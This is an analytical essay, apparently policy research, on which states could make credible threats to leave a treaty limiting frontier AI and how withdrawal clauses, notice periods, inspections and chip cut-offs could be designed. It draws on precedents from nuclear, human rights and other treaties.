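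Evidence of human rights abuses also survives a state's exit better than evidence of a weapons programme. Refugees can testify from abroad, and some records and photographs leave the country with them, but a uranium stockpile can disappear within weeks of the inspectors' departure. This is largely why continuing jurisdiction works reasonably well for a court and would be much harder to use against a state with a hidden weapons programme.

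A large group of members leaving together would do the court more harm than a single departure. Each departure removes a country whose police must arrest suspects, and enough of them would leave the court short of money and places to operate. The concessions fit this pattern. The ICC's members compromised in 2013 when they feared losing many African states, and the Council of Europe did so in 2019 for Russia, which supplied much of its money and many of its cases. Burundi received no concessions when it left the ICC on its own.

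## Whose threat to leave an AI treaty would be believed?

No binding international treaty limits frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, so no government has yet threatened to leave one. A Council of Europe convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights and democracy, but it doesn't limit what models can do or require inspections of the companies that train them. Predictions about who could use a threat to leave an AI treaty have to be based on how governments have behaved in other treaties and which countries now have advanced AI.

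Suppose the United States, China and other countries agreed to limit the training of more capable models and to let inspectors check their data centres. The United States would be the leading state, the member furthest ahead in AI, and China the most important lagging state. In the bargaining model, a state's threat to leave is believable if leaving would harm it less than complying. The other members have reason to make concessions only if the threat is believable and the state's exit would hurt them badly.

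### How far behind China is

China's best public models are mostly open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since the best publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November, and by this method the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

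The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, compared closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI. The British government's AI Security Institute had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and estimated that it was four to seven months behind. Earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months.

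All these figures compare released models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true American lead could be longer. A government deciding whether to believe a threat would also need to know about the private models, and would probably have to guess how capable they are.

### Why the leader's threat is strong

The United States would keep almost everything it needs to develop AI if it left an AI treaty. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, a widely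 used chip from the American company Nvidia. The Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee has about 14 times as much.

The United States still depends on other countries for chips. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory punish an American exit by withholding supplies, but Taiwan is unlikely to try because it depends on American help against China.

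The leading country might also lose more by complying. Inspectors in an American data centre could learn how the best models work, which would be very valuable to a competitor, whereas inspectors in a Chinese one would mostly see methods that American companies already have or have moved beyond. The United States would therefore have a stronger reason than China to refuse the same demand for access.

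If the country with most of the computing power left, the treaty would lose most of its value to the other members, because they would be limiting their own companies while that country carried on. Some of them would probably leave too. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that withdrawals seldom spread, but are more likely to when a powerful state goes first. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries had left by 2017.

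The same research contains some evidence that an economically powerful state's departure can help an organisation survive, because the remaining members agree more easily. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American exit from the World Health Organization may have helped the other members conclude a pandemic treaty. But countries can share information about viruses without the United States, whereas a treaty limiting AI would achieve little without the largest developer.

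The main thing the United States would lose by leaving is the treaty's limit on China. China would be very unlikely to stay bound once its main rival was free, so both countries would return to a race. How much this would hurt the United States depends on why it joined. If it joined to slow China down, the harm would be smaller, because it was ahead by several months before the treaty. If it joined because it feared that any country, including itself, might lose control of a powerful model, the harm would be greater, because a lead of several months would do little to reduce that danger. An American threat to leave would therefore be most believable from a government that had never worried much about losing control of a model.

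### Why the laggard's exit would also matter

Other governments tried hard to keep North Korea in the NPT, although it was far behind the nuclear powers, because even a few bombs would have made it dangerous. If a single unrestrained AI developer could endanger everyone, governments would have the same reason to keep a country in an AI treaty when its models are a few months behind the best.

There is already some evidence that trailing models can do harm. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to the browser's more than 200 million users. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack six versions of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This was a controlled test, and faster delivery of fixes would remove much of the danger, so it is far from showing that a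 trailing developer could cause a catastrophe. But it does show that a model half a year behind in cybersecurity can still do harm.

China's lag would also matter less under a treaty that capped new models at the level of today's best. If China left and kept up its recent pace, it would reach the cap in about three months by Raschka's measure, or six to seven months in cybersecurity, and would then move ahead of every country still complying. That would give the remaining members very little time to respond.

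The remaining members could answer a Chinese exit by lifting the cap for themselves, and the United States has the computing power to restart quickly. That would limit the military and commercial harm to them, but it would end the treaty. If they had wanted the cap because they thought more capable models were unsafe in anyone's hands, they would have lost what they joined for. The remaining members would therefore lose a lot whether China or the United States left, and the two countries differ more in what each would itself lose by leaving.

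### What chips have to do with it

China still relies on American chips for much of its most advanced AI work. Chinese companies have got round limits on importing them by renting computing power in other countries, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. According to BIS (2026), a statement from the Commerce Department's export control bureau, the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to evade existing restrictions.

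According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, under 1 per cent of the Inner Mongolian site's estimated capacity. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several linked data centres. Those already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

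Chinese companies expect losing overseas computing power to hurt them. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, Moonshot thinks that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all such access. Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is already late, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one.

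Doubling the interval between releases would greatly change Raschka's measure. Suppose Moonshot's next major model again arrives 64 days behind, and no other company releases a better open-weight model in the meantime. The lag would then peak at about eight months if releases are six months apart, and at about fourteen months if they are a year apart.

Being cut off also gets worse with time. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. If the world's total grew at the same rate, a country that had 10 per cent of it and received nothing more would have 5 per cent after nine months and 2.5 per cent after eighteen. China makes its own chips, so its share would fall more slowly. But Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produces only about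 a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

This dependence is a strong reason to doubt a Chinese threat to leave only if staying would give China chips that it would lose by leaving. Other countries had little they could take away from North Korea's nuclear programme, but China would find it hard to replace Nvidia. The November rule, however, already applies to China without a treaty. If it still applied after China joined, China would lose no chips by leaving because, like Iran in 2025, it would already be under the penalty.

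Chip dependence therefore makes leaving more harmful to a laggard only if the leader supplies chips to treaty members and would cut off any state that left. The United States might dislike this arrangement, because the chips would strengthen China, which would keep any it had already imported. Renting out computing power works better, since the owner can switch it off on the day a customer's government leaves the treaty.

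China might join a treaty it wished did not exist if the offer were good enough. Slapin draws on an argument by the political scientist Lloyd Gruber that some states join organisations only because others will go ahead without them and being left out would be worse. A state that joined for that reason could not easily make a believable threat to leave, because the other members would know that it thought being left out was worse.

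| State | What it would lose by leaving | Loss to the others | Is its threat believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | Limits on its rival, but few chips or models | Very high | Usually |
| Lagging state that gets chips through the treaty | Future chips and computing power, and limits on its rival | High | Seldom |
| Lagging state that gets no chips through the treaty | Limits on its rival | High | Often |

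The estimates in the table are judgements, and the last row is the least certain. A lagging state may value the limits on its rival more than the leader does, because they keep the gap from growing. If American companies had to stop at a cap, China would gain time to catch up, and it would lose that time by leaving the treaty. That makes a Chinese threat to leave somewhat less believable than an American one, even without a supply of chips.

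Countries with much weaker AI industries would have less influence. France or Malaysia could harm the treaty by leaving and then offering data centres to developers who wanted to escape the limits. But those data centres would need American chips, which the United States could refuse to sell. A small country's exit would be dangerous mainly if a large supplier supported it.

### Would a shrinking lead make the leader leave?

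Declining states tend to leave treaties and rising ones tend to wait, so if China is catching up in AI, the United States has a reason to use its threat early and China has a reason to be patient. Raschka's figures offer some support for the idea that China is catching up. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. But three releases are weak evidence of a trend, and they all came before the November rule.

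The rule could reverse the positions. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that China may lag by up to nine months. If the Chinese government expected to fall further behind each year, its bargaining position would be best now. Restrictions on chips might therefore make China more inclined to threaten to leave, while a promise of chips for members would make that threat less believable. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think China's rapid construction of power stations could help it narrow the gap in the longer run, which would again favour patience.

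The finding about declining states is only limited evidence here, because it concerns a country's overall power, and China has been gaining on the United States in overall power for decades, regardless of AI. A declining leader may also have reason to stay in a treaty. In Slapin's model, a leader that expects to change places with the laggard has reason to prefer a union in which members have vetoes and cannot leave, because it may need that protection later. Similarly, an American government that expected China to overtake it might value a treaty that would still bind China afterwards. Whether a shrinking lead made the United States more likely to leave would depend largely on how far it trusted China to comply once China was ahead.

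### American threats after January 2026

In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. On its face, this should make any American threat to leave an AI treaty easier to believe, because a government that gives up dozens of memberships at once evidently worries little about a reputation for leaving.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only a handful of formal organisations on the list, out of about 90 to which the United States belongs. They include the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Some of the other bodies, such as the United Nations University, do not have states as members, so the United States had no membership to give up. It stayed in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes, and in the United Nations, where it has a veto. It seems to leave only bodies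 in which it has little influence, and an AI treaty would almost certainly give it a lot.

American behaviour in security agreements is better evidence. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal, despite having great influence in both, because it wanted to do things they prevented. A limit on American AI companies could easily make it want to leave an AI treaty for the same reason.

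The 2026 withdrawals also reduce the value of an American promise to stay in a treaty. In its 2018 dispute with the Universal Postal Union, the United States said what it wanted, got most of it and stayed. A government that leaves many organisations at once gives the other members much less opportunity to change its mind. They might reasonably suspect that it, or the next president, would leave an AI treaty whatever they conceded. Suppose they put the chance of an American exit at 50 per cent if they refuse a demand and 40 per cent if they accept it. A concession that weakened inspections for everyone would then reduce the risk by only ten percentage points, and the members could be right to refuse it even if they fully believed the threat.

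Some of the announced withdrawals may never take effect, and a later administration could reverse others. Either outcome would make the United States look less determined to leave without making it seem a more dependable member.

### What would change the ranking

On present evidence, the United States could make the more believable threat, mainly because it would keep its computing power. Chinese companies will provide the first real test of that judgement in 2027. If Moonshot loses its overseas computing power and still releases a major model every six months, chips matter less than its own forecast suggests, and a promise to supply them would do little to keep China in a treaty. Z.AI has already released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size). The company says it can match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirmed this, or if a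 Chinese company trained a leading model entirely on Huawei chips, that would also suggest that a promise of chips would have little influence on China.

Evidence about which models are dangerous could matter even more. If only the best models turned out to pose a catastrophic risk, and countries could reliably defend themselves against weaker ones, other members would have less to fear from a laggard's exit as long as the leader stayed in and kept its advantage. But if models six months behind the best could help someone make a biological weapon, a laggard's exit could do as much harm as the leader's. Members would then have reason to give in to a Chinese threat to leave, even if they thought it was probably a bluff.

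American intentions would be hardest to judge. A serious accident involving an American model could persuade Washington that it needed the limits for its own safety, which would make its threats to leave much less believable. The other members could watch for signs that American companies were preparing for an exit, such as building data centres much larger than the treaty allowed them to use.

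## How an AI agreement could make threats to leave less useful

Governments have only started to discuss limits on advanced AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold talks, which the White House said would begin by November. A treaty would come much later, if at all, so its designers can still set the rules for withdrawal before any government faces an inspection it wants to avoid.

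### What the drafts say about leaving

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Members would also keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in monitored facilities. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

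The draft's withdrawal clause borrows the NPT's "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests" but requires 12 months' notice. During that time, the leaving state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. It must send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the Council approves, or permanently disable them. Even after leaving, it can still face "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. A state could therefore still leave, but it would lose most of what it might hope to gain by leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duties during the notice period go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents this "orderly withdrawal" as one of the draft's alternatives to military conflict.

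Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends milder terms. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out when members could safely relax the limits. If members could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier on four months' notice. Finke includes this right mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and would leave it out if no such country existed.

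A third proposal relies on hardware. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A", in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China could destroy the data centres if it found that the United States had broken the deal.

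Research on verification often does not address such questions. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, covers technical ways to check and enforce an AI agreement, but not the institutions that would judge violations or the problems of law and sovereignty.

### How long should the notice period be?

Suppose a treaty freezes AI models at their present level, and the lagging state is three months behind. Three months is a short gap to assume for China. It matches Raschka's measure of public models, but Scher and colleagues put the gap at around six months and Finke at around seven. When a member gives notice that it will withdraw, the others have to find out what it is doing, agree on a response and carry it out. Assume the first step takes one month and the second takes two. If the response requires a new data centre, Finke's figures suggest the third step would take four to 12 months. The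 fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned at gigawatt scale will take 12. The others would then be ready seven to 15 months after the notice.

The table compares when the leaving state could surpass today's best models with when the other states would be ready, both in months from the day of the notice.

| Leaving state | Notice period | Passes today's best | Others need 7 months | Others need 15 months |
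|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging, obeys until it leaves | 3 months | Month 6 | 1 month late | 9 months late |
| Lagging, obeys until it leaves | 12 months | Month 15 | 8 months early | Just in time |
| Leading, obeys until it leaves | 3 months | Month 3 | 4 months late | 12 months late |
| Leading, obeys until it leaves | 12 months | Month 12 | 5 months early | 3 months late |
| Lagging, breaks the freeze at once | Either | Month 3 | 4 months late | 12 months late |

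With three months' notice, the other states are late in every case in the table. Twelve months is usually enough if the leaving state obeys the treaty until the notice period ends, but makes no difference if it starts training on the day it gives notice. A treaty that let lagging states catch up with the best existing models would also give the other states less time, because a lagging state could close the gap lawfully before it left.

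A gap of seven months would give the others four more months to respond to a lagging state. Three months' notice would then be enough if they needed seven months, but not if they needed fifteen. But a lagging state might catch up in less than three months. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a state could gain a large advantage almost instantly by using software techniques the agreement had banned. On the other hand, a government with idle data centres could respond faster than the table assumes.

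Suppose leading and lagging states are three months apart and the other members need seven months to respond to an exit. With Finke's four months' notice, they would be ready just in time if a lagging state left and obeyed the notice period, but three months late if a leading state did. Finke chose four months to address a different danger, that a country outside the treaty might build a data centre and catch up while members waited for permission to compete. Twelve months' notice could trap an honest member in that situation. The members could instead raise the limits together, as the Executive Council can in MIRI's draft if both its members agree. They could then keep a long notice period for individual exits, although a member would still have to wait if it were the only one to see the danger.

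The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a stricter rule. It requires 12 months' notice and, as Finke notes, keeps a state bound if it is fighting a war when the notice period ends. This prevents a state from leaving in the middle of a crisis, but a crisis is also when a state may be most believable in claiming that its survival is at stake.

### Notice that cannot be put on hold

An AI treaty could require a state that gives notice of withdrawal to either let the notice run out or cancel it, and could treat suspending the notice as cancelling it. If the state later decided to leave after all, it would have to give the full notice again. The reason for such a rule is North Korea's claim in 2003 that it owed only one more day of notice. The withdrawal clause in MIRI's draft does not mention suspension, and Finke leaves open how members should treat a disputed withdrawal.

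The rule would take away a compromise that helped end the 1993 crisis. Negotiators could preserve some of that flexibility by letting the members postpone an exit once, to a fixed date, while the leaving state kept all its obligations. A state could still give notice, cancel it and start again every year, but it would have less reason to do so if giving notice immediately stopped deliveries of new chips.

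### Monitoring until the last day

The table shows why inspectors need access throughout the notice period. North Korea expelled its inspectors two weeks before it announced its exit in 2003, so other governments could not check what it was doing when they most needed to know. The MIRI draft requires a leaving state to cooperate for the full 12 months, and an AI treaty could also make inspections more frequent as soon as a state gives notice.

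Monitoring an AI agreement would probably require inspectors inside data centres. Scher and colleagues think that a chip's owner could get round current remote monitoring by exploiting its security weaknesses. They would keep inspectors on site or switch the chips off until the technology improves. A state about to become a competitor again will be especially unwilling to have foreigners in its data centres, and it can lock them out. The other members would then have to rely on what they can measure from outside, such as a site's power use, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues say that these measurements give only some clues about what the chips are doing, so members should plan for the possibility that they will not know.

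### Inquiries that continue after exit

The treaty could also state that leaving does not end an inquiry that has already begun, as the International Criminal Court's founding treaty does. That treaty still left room for Rodrigo Duterte's lawyers to dispute whether a preliminary examination counted as an inquiry. An AI treaty could avoid that dispute by defining the start of an inquiry as the day a member files a formal complaint. MIRI's draft already sets deadlines that run from such a complaint, giving the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself.

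An inquiry that continues after a state withdraws is much less useful if inspectors lose access. The inquiry into Duterte could draw on witnesses and bodies, but a company can delete the records of a training run within hours. A clause keeping inquiries open would therefore work best if the treaty also required data centres to store copies of their logs abroad while the state was still a member. A rival might also file a complaint just to keep a member tied to the treaty. Ending inquiries after a year unless independent experts found a reason to continue would reduce this abuse but not eliminate it.

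### Chips and models after membership

MIRI's draft would have a leaving state give up all its large chip clusters, including those it owned before it joined. Plan A is narrower. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one of Plan A's principles is that progress should be reversible, so if the deal fails, the computing power built since it began would be destroyed. This would return a state to roughly where it was when it signed. Members could also agree on a rule that is narrower still and covers only the chips a state had received through the agreement.

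The fuel rods that the 1994 deal left in North Korea show why such a duty should take effect before a state leaves. Chips are bulky enough to count and remove, but models are much harder to recover because anyone with access to the file can copy it. If an agreement lets members use advanced models, the supplier should run them on its own computers and sell access, which it can end.

These duties could also encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent, because a government that must surrender its data centres after giving notice may instead expel the inspectors without notice. Finke similarly argues that states are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty, especially when members cannot shut down one another's chips. The narrow version is easier to defend, since under it a state loses only what it gained by joining.

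### Supply cut-offs that need no vote

If members of the agreement got access to chips and rented computing power, contracts and export licences could end that access automatically when a state left. Snapback, the mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, is the best precedent for getting round a veto, but it did not compel states to enforce the restored sanctions. A cutoff of chips might be enforced better, because a few companies control much of the supply and must decide to ship each delivery.

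How quickly a cut-off works depends on where the chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that cloud companies can already refuse service to a customer, but the customer may move to a country with looser rules, and the companies can't cut off chips the customer owns. Switching off chips remotely would require new hardware, which would take years to design and even longer to replace the chips already in use. Scher and colleagues mention two options but left both out of the draft: chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, and "killswitches" that would let the United States and China shut off each other's clusters.

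Automatic penalties are dangerous when the trigger is a judgement that could be wrong. That risk applies to secret violations, which have to be inferred, but not to a notice of withdrawal, which everyone can see. A false alarm that led to the destruction of a country's data centres could start a war. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that under Plan A governments would still have to trust the declarations, the monitoring equipment, the rules of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. Much of the equipment does not exist yet, and Friedman notes that the plan allows about three years to get from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement.

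A safer design would reserve automatic cut-offs for formal notice and completed exit, and use measures that members can reverse. New deliveries could stop on the day a state gives notice, and its access to rented computing power could end on the day it leaves. The state would have a reason to cancel its notice, because doing so would restore its supplies. This would not deter threats short of formal notice, which a government could keep making without penalty.

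### Making each restriction cost something

Iran's experience suggests that an AI treaty needs rules for a member that stays but gradually shuts inspectors out. In the inspection game, the other members accepted four cuts of 0.2 because they would have lost 0.3 in each confrontation. If they could use a response agreed in advance that reversed the cut, and lost only 0.1 by doing so, they would have good reason to respond to the first cut.

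Some proposals already include part of such a scale. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes sending serious or repeated violations to an international enforcement body, which could lead to export controls and loss of shared computing power. MIRI's draft lists extra monitoring, surrender of hardware and sanctions, but lets the Executive Council choose among them after it finds a violation. Iran was able to take advantage of this kind of discretion because someone always had a reason to wait.

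A treaty could tie the early steps to the length of the interruption instead. For example, if monitoring equipment at a data centre stopped transmitting, the state would have to explain why after 36 hours and admit inspectors after five days. It would receive no new chips after two weeks and would lose rented computing power after a month. The first two deadlines match those for complaints in MIRI's draft, and the others are assumptions. The treaty should count the total length of interruptions over a year, because otherwise a state could avoid the two-week penalty by restoring the equipment every thirteenth day.

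Some interruptions will be innocent, and some will follow an attack, as in Iran. The first steps should therefore be to replace the lost information, not to punish the state. If a site is unsafe, the state could offer its power records, send its logs to inspectors elsewhere or switch off the chips until inspections can resume. Penalties would begin only if it refused every substitute. Members would then not need to decide why the cameras stopped recording, which they could argue about for years.

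### Reviews that can change the rules

Some governments will have real complaints, for example that a limit on training has become pointless or that inspectors are passing commercial secrets to a rival. MIRI's draft provides for a review conference every three years, and Scher and colleagues say the interval may need to be shorter. Other members can recommend amendments, but the Executive Council does not have to adopt them.

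In the postal dispute of 2018, the United States gave notice only after a special congress had rejected its proposals. Members will still have reason to threaten to leave if they can raise complaints at a meeting but cannot change anything there. An AI agreement would need reviews at least once a year, at which a large majority of members could adjust technical limits. The members could rule that no change applies to an inquiry already under way, so that a member under suspicion could not use the review as a defence.

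Regular reviews also give governments repeated occasions to make threats. Finke sees a similar problem with agreements that expire on a fixed date, because everyone who wants to influence the decision knows when to apply pressure. Threats at scheduled times still seem better than a crisis at a time the accused state chooses.

### When the accused can block the response

The Executive Council in MIRI's draft can order an inspection of a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But it must decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself or a friendly country, much as permanent members of the UN Security Council can use their vetoes. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors.

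Scher and colleagues deal with this partly by letting members act alone. Each of the two powers would run its own intelligence effort, and any member with "credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence could take Protective Actions. It would have to try sanctions and similar measures first, unless the case was urgent, and the Council would review the action afterwards. This avoids the veto, but it makes force the last resort between two countries with nuclear weapons, and each would have reason to doubt that the other would use it.

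A less drastic change would be to reverse the vote, so that an inspection would go ahead unless both the United States and China voted to stop it. Neither could then block an inspection alone. The rule treats them equally, which might make it acceptable to both. A country could still refuse to admit inspectors, but unlike a lawful veto, this would be an open breach of the agreement and would trigger the graded penalties.

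Those penalties would still hurt China more than the United States, which would keep most of its computing power whatever the other members did. MIRI researchers argue that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access can enforce a halt even if some countries don't join. That is plausible if the absent country is small, but it is hard to see how it could work if the United States left. The other members would have much leverage over the United States only if its chips needed foreign approval to run or its data centres were on foreign soil, and an American government would have to agree to either arrangement.

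### Harsh terms and the decision to join

Every rule that makes leaving harder also makes joining less attractive. Daßler and colleagues point out that before the European Union expanded eastwards, the countries about to join successfully demanded a right to leave, because the existing members would be able to outvote them. Most countries would be in an even weaker position in a coalition run by the United States and China. Ford would treat a country's refusal to promise the return of nuclear equipment as a sign that it might want nuclear weapons. Refusing harsh exit terms in an AI treaty would be much weaker evidence of bad intentions, since an honest government might fear for its companies' secrets or its independence.

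An example with assumed numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose that with mild exit terms, the United States and China have a 60 per cent chance of both joining, and the treaty then has a 50 per cent chance of lasting ten years. The overall chance of a lasting treaty is 30 per cent. Harsh terms might raise the chance of lasting to 80 per cent. They would be worth including if the chance of both joining fell to 40 per cent (32 per cent overall), but not if it fell to 35 per cent (28 per cent overall).

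A government that expects to comply has little to fear from a ban on suspended notice, inquiries that continue after a member leaves, or monitoring during the notice period. Surrendering every data centre, or giving a rival the power to destroy them, would be a serious risk even for a government that never meant to cheat. Negotiators should therefore seek the first three rules from the start and ask for the other two only if governments become much more frightened of AI than they are now.

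Supplying chips and computing power only to members would give states that value them a reason to join an AI agreement and to stay in it. Daßler and colleagues note that a right to leave does little damage in an organisation whose benefits go only to members, but undermines one whose benefits reach everybody. Restraint in AI development is a benefit of the second kind, because a state that leaves still gains from the others' caution while it lasts.

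Governments might also accept stricter exit terms if the agreement were shorter. Finke's five-year agreement could require any member that left early to give a year's notice and accept full monitoring, but let every member leave freely at the end. However, Finke warns that if companies expected the agreement to lapse, they would spend its last months preparing to race.
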